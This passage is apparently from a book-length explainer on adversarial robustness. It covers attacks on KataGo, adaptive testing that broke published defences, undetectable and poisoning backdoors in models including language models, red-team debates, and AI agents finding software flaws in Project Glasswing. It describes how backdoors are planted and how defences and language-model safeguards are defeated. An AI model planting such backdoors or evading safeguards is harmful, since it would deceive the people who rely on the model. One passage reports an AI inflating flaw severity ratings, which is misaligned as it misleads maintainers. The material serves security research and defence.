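The fixed defence looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks, but learning attackers beat it most of the time. A trained defence, frozen so that it no longer learned, held up much better, which a single fixed choice of door could never do. It did less well on pictures of handwritten digits, where learning attackers beat it 36 and 39 per cent of the time. When both sides learned at once, the outcome varied greatly from run to run.

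The defence that monitored queries lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 0.3 percentage points at most. Adversarial training did much less to stop these attacks. Without query monitoring, learning attackers succeeded every time against the adversarially trained classifier too.

### Repeated attacks on a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The game should suit training through competition because a program can play millions of games against itself. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned this way and became far better than any human player. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not see its parameters. It started against early, weak versions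 of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's compute and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

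Training this cyclic attack took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. The attack won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. (A visit is one step in its search of possible continuations.) Two perfect players who took black equally often would each win half their games, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. The adversary played badly and lost to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, so the circle in this game includes players of very different skill. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

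In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions that arise in the cyclic attack. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after retraining. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two further defences. One was nine rounds of alternating training. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and with a figure for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

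| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
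| KataGo, May 2024, positions from later attacks added | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine alternating rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| | Cyclic, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

More search generally helped KataGo, but the original attack still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which took more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In a different attack, called the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The gift attack took 6 per cent of the compute used to train its target.

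In each of the nine alternating rounds, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze KataGo and retrained the adversary. With a moderate amount of search, KataGo learned to beat each adversary more than 95 per cent of the time and kept beating the earlier ones. Its training data still included games from all the previous rounds, which had much the same effect as a pool of past opponents.

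So the problem was too little variety in the pool, not KataGo cycling through defences and forgetting old ones. Every adversary in the pool captured a ring of stones, varying the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to have learned to defend against them one at a time. Three of the intermediate versions looked more robust because the adversaries trained against them won relatively few games. The ninth adversary beat those versions too, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training.

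The alternating rounds made attacks harder. A new adversary trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's compute won most games at 512 visits, but almost none at 4,096. The ninth adversary, which had trained through every round and used 26 per cent of the program's compute, was still winning at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test whether KataGo's focus on local patterns caused the weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the transformer's strength as "just shy of superhuman". It lost most of its games to a retrained cyclic adversary and 2.5 per cent even to the original one, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself tends not to explore strange positions that neither side would normally create.

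Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that keep a varied population of strategies or aim for an equilibrium directly. One equilibrium method has mastered Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. Another option is to train against many more attacks, but in the nine alternating rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence. Searches that need less compute might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which a player makes mistakes, without training an attacker.

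## Testing a defence and deciding when to stop

Replaying the attacks a system was retrained on reveals little about whether it is now safe, and even new attacks generated by the same method make the defence look stronger than it is. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that once a defender has trained against the strongest known attack, that attack is probably no longer the strongest. A convincing test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

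### Running an adaptive test

The defender first writes down the threat model, so everyone agrees on what would count as a break. If an email provider claims only that spammers can't get through by adding 30 words, an attack that adds 200 is worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

The tester then receives the full design, including the code and the trained model. Attackers often find out how a defence works, so security engineers assume attackers know everything except a few small secrets, such as keys. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by sending queries. Random numbers newly drawn for each input meet both conditions. A fixed set of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Working code also saves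 the tester time. One team took five times as long to rebuild published defences as to evaluate them.

The tester needs a stated budget of time, queries and compute, at least as large as a serious attacker's, and the freedom to change the attack after each failure. Different kinds of attack are more useful than several nearly identical ones, which add little. The tester can combine one that uses the model's gradients, one that uses only its verdicts and one developed on a substitute model, and ask why each fails.

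The results should include the cost of each successful attack as well as the success rate. Suppose a tester spends $50,000 and finds five working attacks, or $10,000 each. That is too much for a criminal who earns $500 from an attack, but not if the same attack works on a thousand customers. The success rate should also count a case as lost if any of the attacks beats it. If one attack beats 30 cases out of 100 and another beats a different 30, each has a success rate of 30 per cent, but an attacker who tries both beats 60 cases.

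When an attack fails, the tester may have made a mistake. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several warning signs. One long step along the gradient should not work better than many short ones, and random changes should not succeed where the gradient fails. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who sees only outputs. The success rate should reach 100 per cent when the tester removes all limits on the changes, since an attacker could then replace the picture with one of something else.

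### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which did not remove the adversarial examples. Some cleaned each picture with a step that has no usable gradient. The cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original, so an attacker can ignore that step when calculating the gradient and still change the picture in roughly the right direction. If a defence alters pictures at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to break six of the seven completely and the other partly.

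Adversarial training did better. A classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method still labelled 47 per cent of small photographs correctly under attack. Four of the other defences, when used on their own, fell to between 0 and 9 per cent on the same photographs, with the same limit on how much the attacker could change them.

The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, but the tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got round all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, using only known techniques. The original tests had often reused an attack built to beat an earlier defence. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest outputs in each layer of a network. This made the model's scores jump after tiny changes to a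 picture, which disrupted attacks that relied on the gradient but did not stop attacks that used only the model's final outputs.

No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people cannot automate adaptive attacks. That conclusion now looks too strong, since agents like those in *Claudini* write and tune attack algorithms themselves.

Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both studies, described the field's record in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His example was a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. The classifier labelled 92 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, and its accuracy rose under its creators' own attack. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient one way raised accuracy, following it the other way should lower it. He changed one character of the code, and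 accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

By then researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years. In 2020 the best accuracy under attack on a standard set of photographs seemed to be heading for about 90 per cent, but it had since levelled off. Carlini expected language models to be harder to evaluate. He could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he thought nobody knew how to do that for a language model, partly because nobody can write a formula for a harmful answer. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

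Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results do not show what share of all defences would fail. Athalye and colleagues, however, examined every defence at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. A good result in the developers' own test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

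$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.003$$

The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But at a rate of 0.3 per cent, an attacker with 1,000 tries succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.95$$

However many attacks a tester tries without success, the tester cannot rule out a success rate at which an attacker with the same number of tries would almost certainly succeed at least once. To hold an attacker with 1,000 tries to a 1 per cent chance of success, the defender needs each try to succeed less than about 0.001 per cent of the time. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 tries without a success.

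Even then, the figure applies only to that tester's attacks. A different attacker may know a method that works half the time. The calculation also assumes independent attempts, but a thousand rewordings of one trick provide little more evidence than a single attempt. An attacker who learns from failures also does better on later attempts.

Random testing is weaker still because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

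A practical rule for ending tests is to estimate in advance what a successful attack would be worth to an attacker, and to stop when capable new testers cannot find one while spending less than that. A defender who waits for proof that no attacks remain will never finish. Testing should continue if doubling the budget still raises the success rate, or if a new tester soon finds a kind of attack that the others missed. If even one successful attack would do unacceptable damage, more testing is unlikely to be enough, and the defender should limit what an attacker can do after getting through.

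### Christiano and Dai on red teams

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed whether such testing could make an advanced AI system secure. Christiano hoped for a system that could withstand any adversary no smarter than the best AI that could be built with the available compute. He did not expect security against every adversary, since a powerful enough one could break into the building. He thought adversarial training was "the only live contender" for building such a system.

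Dai knew of two ways to secure a system: prove it secure, or find and fix its flaws before an adversary does. A proof would require a precise definition of "no smarter than the best AI", and he saw no way to write one that made the proof easier. Finding flaws is the job of a red team, the people or programs that attack a system on the defender's behalf. Dai objected that a red team removes only the classes of flaw its particular abilities let it find, and that another AI built with the same compute might have different abilities and find others. Christiano's plan also needed a human judge to teach the red team which failures were catastrophic, and Dai expected some catastrophes that no human judge would recognise.

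Christiano replied that he had no solution "or anything close" but saw a plausible approach. He hoped to make harmful inputs steadily harder to find, rather than to find every flaw. One method was to split each task among many copies of a system, so that no copy reads the whole input. If a certain phrase makes a copy fail, an attacker would have trouble getting that phrase to any copy. Repeating the process might make attacks exponentially harder. Christiano expected it to remove flaws the system inherited from its human judge, but not flaws introduced by training. He later added that this way of splitting tasks could not work on its own.

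Dai's point about classes of flaw fits the record of broken defences, many of which were beaten by well-known techniques that the original testers had not adapted properly. But he went too far in saying that defenders cannot hope to secure a system this way against adversaries even slightly smarter than themselves. Finding a flaw does not always take superior ability. A Go adversary that loses to amateurs beat KataGo. A defender with full access may also find flaws before a smarter attacker does, but has to find all the ones that matter, because an attacker needs only one.

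Christiano's limit on the adversary is reasonable, and cryptographers use a similar one when they assume that nobody can carry out 2¹²⁸ operations. But cryptographers can often also show that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem that experts have studied for decades without solving. Nobody has a comparable argument for adversarial training. The objection about the judge matters more for an AI system whose worst failures are hard to define than for spam or malware, where a program can check whether an attack worked.

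Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tried adversarial training on a task meant to resemble the high-stakes case. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets injured, and built a tool to help people find its mistakes. In an update on the audio site TYPE III AUDIO, they said their announcement had been too positive given their "somewhat weak results".

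### Certified bounds

A proof can cover attacks that no tester has tried. In the original four-word spam filter, a message with "free" and "winner" scores 3.5, and no single permitted edit lowers the score by more than 2. The message therefore scores at least 1.5 after one edit, and the filter still blocks it because the score is above 1. That minimum of 1.5 is a certified bound for one edit, but two edits can lower the score to 0.3.

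Exact calculations of this kind are often too expensive even for neural networks of modest size. A cheaper method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, above one half, then no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

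$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change to a picture is found by squaring the change in each brightness value, adding the squares and taking the square root. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a bound of that size covers changing one value from black to white, or changing all 150,000 values in a photograph by just under 0.003 each. More noise can extend the bound but makes the pictures harder to classify.

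The bound guarantees that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is right. A defender can calculate a bound for each new picture but cannot know whether an attacker has already altered it. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which beats certified defences by making changes that are larger than the bound allows but still look natural. The classifier then gives the wrong answer even though the proof remains valid. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues also estimated that the best uncertified defences were often orders of magnitude more robust than certified ones, though such estimates depend on the quality of the testing.

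### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing is harder still if the defender did not train the system. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company installs a backdoor, a hidden way to control the classifier's answers. It then sells applicants advice on which small changes to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, will guarantee approval.

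One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. The company adds a step that checks whether certain digits in the application form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it works normally. The bank cannot find any input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original unless it can forge a signature. Someone who read the code might still notice the signature check.

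Another version withstands a full inspection of the model. The company uses the prescribed data and training algorithm but chooses starting numbers that only look random. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient program can distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and do not extend to large language models.

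These backdoors also limit what anyone can learn about robustness from a finished model. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, but a company using it planted an undetectable backdoor. The backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example for every input, yet it would pass any efficient test that the honest classifier passed. The bank would need evidence about the training itself. For example, it could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the company had used them correctly.

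An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model a hidden rule through the labels of the training examples. The training procedure must be able to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way.

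Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender does need examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which access to the model's parameters does not by itself provide.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

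*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to people washing germs off their hands without seeing them.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping around so that 99 + 1 is 0 and 0 − 1 is 99, and gets a random 15 per cent of questions wrong. To find 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks for 37 + 80 and 45 − 80. The right answers are 17 and 65. The user then asks for 17 + 65 and gets 82. All three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time, so most runs succeed. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong when asked directly.

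A similar method works on a learned model if the right answers follow a simple enough pattern, such as a nearly linear one. The defender queries the model on inputs that each look like a random draw from ordinary data, then combines the answers into one for the suspicious input. Randomised smoothing does not offer the same protection, because it queries only inputs close to the suspicious one. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

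Goldwasser and colleagues make assumptions about the task, so the defender does not have to trust the model. But these assumptions are demanding, and a task such as malware detection probably does not follow such a simple pattern. The method is also only worth using if it takes fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch.

Christiano and three colleagues studied a related problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), where the input that triggers the backdoor is chosen at random. With unlimited compute, defending is exactly as hard as learning. With limited compute, it is easier than learning, but impossible if the attacker can choose from a class of models rich enough to hide how a model works.

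### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, examine when a defence is possible at all. They limit the attacker and defender by the size of the circuits each can use, which is a measure of compute. This avoids the problem of defining how smart an adversary is, which had troubled Dai. Their theorem is that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

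- **An adversarial defence.** The defender can train an accurate model that either answers most of an attacker's queries correctly or recognises the attack, without raising an alarm over ordinary queries.
- **A watermark.** The maker of a model can write ordinary-looking queries that expose a copy. Someone who takes the model and has much less compute than its maker will get too many of them wrong, while someone with enough compute to train a separate model can answer them.
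- **A transferable attack.** An attacker can write ordinary-looking queries that cause too many errors for every defender with comparable compute.

The proof uses a game between a player who plants a watermark and one who tries to remove it. Each player can use any circuit of the permitted size as a strategy. Like the two-door game, this game has an equilibrium in random strategies. If the remover does well enough at equilibrium, a defender can run the remover's strategy alongside an ordinary model and raise an alarm when the strategy flags a suspected attack or its answers differ too often from the model's. If the remover does badly, the other player has ordinary-looking queries that the remover cannot answer. These queries form a watermark if someone with enough compute to train a separate model can answer them, and a transferable attack otherwise.

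The theorem also gives a rule of thumb for how much compute a defender should use. If a defence exists under the theorem's assumptions, about T² operations are enough against an attacker who uses T, so about a trillion are enough against an attacker who uses a million. Głuch and colleagues suggest that failure with this much compute is evidence of a transferable attack. In practice the evidence would be weak, because the theorem does not provide an efficient way to find the defence, and a defender could easily miss it among the game's exponentially many strategies.

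To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues constructed a task in which a line divides the points on a circle into two classes. Half of the examples are encrypted with a scheme that allows calculations on encrypted data. The attacker learns roughly where the line is, then encrypts points close to it, where models make most of their mistakes. A defender cannot tell these from other encrypted points. For a target error rate ε, the attacker needs compute of about 1/ε and can beat defenders with up to about 1/ε². At an error rate of 1 per cent, an attacker with roughly 100 units of compute can beat defenders with up to roughly 10,000.

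This task is artificial, and the theorem does not quite cover it because an encrypted answer can take many correct forms. Głuch and colleagues also proved that any task with a transferable attack must contain a form of cryptographic hardness, so the easiest tasks have no transferable attack.

A defence exists even against an attacker with unlimited compute when the possible rules for the task have a limited VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every combination. It is 2 for lines through the centre of the circle. Modern neural networks can represent so many rules that their VC dimension is enormous, so the guarantee is of little practical use for them.

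## Finding and fixing software flaws

The tactic is most developed for ordinary software, such as operating systems, browsers and the open-source libraries they share, where fixing a flaw seldom impairs the program's normal functions.

Software meets both requirements for the tactic. A computer can easily detect a crash, but some memory errors do damage without causing one, so testers often run the program with AddressSanitizer, which stops it as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. To test an access rule, a script can log in as an ordinary user and try to open someone else's files. A person has to write down the access rule first, whereas the rule against writing outside a program's own memory applies to almost all software. Past flaws also provide plenty to learn from, because programmers repeat one another's mistakes, such as trusting a length stated in a file without checking it.

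### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The earliest fuzzers generated inputs at random, without using the results of earlier runs. Modern ones, such as AFL, record which parts of the code each input reaches. The fuzzer starts with a few valid files, makes a small change to one of them and runs the program on the result. If the changed file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and later makes further changes to it. Otherwise it discards the file.

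Suppose a program crashes only when the first four bytes of a file spell a particular word, and it checks them one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing all four at random takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. A fuzzer that repeatedly takes its best file so far and changes one of the four bytes at random needs only about 4,096. Each change has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right. When it does, the program moves on to the next check, which is new code, so the fuzzer keeps the file. If the program instead compares all four bytes in a single step, a partly correct guess reaches no new code, and the fuzzer again needs billions of tries.

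When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that the tools would help attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recall that fuzzers did help attackers but have since become an essential tool for defenders. Projects such as OSS-Fuzz now run fuzzers on important open-source software.

A fuzzer gets no signal when its inputs come closer to triggering a flaw in code it has already reached. This may explain why a flaw in FFmpeg, one of the most thoroughly fuzzed video libraries in the world, went unnoticed for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records which slice each block of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice", but a file can contain so many slices that a real one gets this number. The decoder then treats empty space as part of the picture and writes outside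 its memory. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame. A fuzzer that produced 1,000 would probably reach no new code by adding more, so it would have no signal to continue towards 65,000.

### Agents that read the code

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that later found the weakness in HAWK, discovered the FFmpeg flaw in early 2026. Carlini and colleagues had put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong and runs the program to test it. It may add logging, revise the hypothesis and test again. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that demonstrates it.

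Many copies of the model can search at once, but they might all find the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave each copy a different file to concentrate on. They had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and started with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. At the end, another copy of the model reviewed each report and discarded flaws that were real but trivial.

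Reading the code helps most when a flaw depends on a combination of circumstances that random changes would almost never produce. The model found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. To trigger it, a number in a network message has to pass two tests, one for being below a limit and another for being above a higher limit. This can happen because OpenBSD compared such numbers by subtracting one from the other, and the result has the wrong sign when they are about two billion apart. A number that far from the expected range passes both tests, and the machine crashes. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

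Agents can also find flaws that cause no crash. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss it, because accepting a forged certificate does not make the library crash.

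Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill at this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. As in its work on HAWK, the model was not retrained on its results, and it learned from failed attempts only within a single run.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

After finding a suspected flaw, the defender has to reproduce it, rate its severity, report it to the software's maintainers, fix it, check the fix, and get users to install the new version.

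Reproducing a memory error is fairly easy, because anyone can run the same input with AddressSanitizer. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 112 such flaws in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. Even so, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, a person needs 5 to 30 minutes to sort each report for Google's Chrome browser, so 10,000 reports would take about 830 to 5,000 hours. Google has now automated much of this work, including reproducing the flaw, removing duplicates and assigning a severity.

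Severity is harder to judge than whether a flaw exists, because it depends on what an attacker could do with the flaw. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to turn into a working attack. In April they found that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) mentions a later analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3 per cent those ratings. Inflated ratings waste maintainers' time and make it harder for them to decide what to fix first.

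Researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average.

A repair can overfit, much as a retrained filter can. A developer might block the exact input in the bug report without fixing the faulty calculation, which another input could still reach. Checking a repair therefore requires rerunning the original input, running the program's ordinary tests to make sure nothing else broke, and searching the repaired version for new ways to reach the same flaw.

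Even a good patch protects only those who install it, and it may arrive too late. According to *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), attackers now exploit vulnerabilities an average of one week before a patch exists.

### The DARPA contests

In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines competed without human help. Each machine had to find flaws in programs written for the occasion, patch its own copies and break into its rivals' copies. DARPA multiplied the scores for attack, defence and how well the patched program still worked, so a machine that stopped every attack by breaking its own program earned nothing. The winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing with a method that calculates which inputs will reach a given part of the code. It then came last in a contest against human teams.

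DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source programs with planted flaws, and the competing systems relied heavily on language models. DARPA reported that in the final they found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* gives the counts as 54 found and 43 patched, which fits those percentages if there were 63 planted flaws. The slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* give the same counts out of 70, which makes the rates 77 and 61 per cent. With either total, the systems patched about 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found, taking 45 minutes on average.

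In DARPA's often quoted cost of about $152 per task, a task means any successful submission, such as a demonstration of a flaw or a patch. Several teams could demonstrate or patch the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct planted flaws. That is still cheap for software of this importance, and it includes the cost of all seven searching the same code.

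The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for such flaws. All 11 patches were for Java programs, and none were for C programs, where memory errors are more common. DARPA then offered the finalists up to $10,000 per project to continue this work on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

### Project Glasswing and the May 2026 figures

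Progress was much faster in 2026. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to the model so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

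Within about a month, these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, with fewer false positives than it expects from human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published these figures on 22 May:

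| What Anthropic counted | Number | Relation to the other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of all severities | 23,019 | |
| Suspected flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | Part of the 23,019 |
| Flaws that people had checked | 1,752 | Part of the 6,202 |
| Flaws confirmed as real | 1,587 | Part of the 1,752 |
| Flaws confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | Part of the 1,587 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Not a part of the 1,587 |
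| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 | Part of the 530 |

These numbers are not successive stages of a single process, because some flaws were reported without first being confirmed. Anthropic sent 1,129 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them straight away. It included the 175 of those flaws that the model rated high or critical in the 530, so about 355 of the 530 had some human assessment. Dividing 530 by 1,587 therefore gives a meaningless 33 per cent. Dividing 75 by 23,019 is worse, because the 75 patches cover only serious flaws, while the 23,019 suspected flaws include flaws of every severity.

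Human reviewers found that 90.6 per cent of the flaws they checked were real and 62.4 per cent were correctly rated high or critical. Anthropic applied the second rate to all 6,202 flaws and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious. The estimate is reasonable, but it assumes that the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, and the reviewers may not have chosen which flaws to check at random.

The figures are more useful for showing where work was piling up. On 22 May, 4,450 suspected flaws rated high or critical were waiting for human review, 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, and 455 reported flaws were waiting for a patch. Faster review would have moved many of the suspected flaws into the queues for reporting and patching, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

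The 14 per cent patch rate probably understates how quickly maintainers worked, because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Companies that scanned their own code with a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fact that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on coordination between strangers. A shortage of people with the time and authority to accept patches therefore seems to limit repairs more than a shortage of machines that can write them.

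### Six months of reports

By 2 November the number of suspected flaws had reached 37,966. Anthropic (2026) reported that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws, or 12 per cent. These figures cover flaws of every severity, so the 12 per cent is not comparable with the 14 per cent in May.

VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on vulnerabilities, is more critical. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes, and only 15 new ones in a period when Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. KIberblick, a German website on AI, traced the discrepancy between 217 and 629 to different definitions. The lower figure is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The higher figure,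 which is the better measure of repairs, is the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

Garrity also points out that the ledger's duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase is evidence that Anthropic sorted its findings poorly, not that other people found the flaws first.

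His doubts about the 94.2 per cent rate are better founded. The rate applies to the 17 per cent of findings that the firms reviewed, and it counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The rate can be much lower for unreviewed reports. Garrity writes that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 and accepted six, all of low severity. Curl is only one project, and experts had already searched its code thoroughly, so the acceptance rate elsewhere may be higher.

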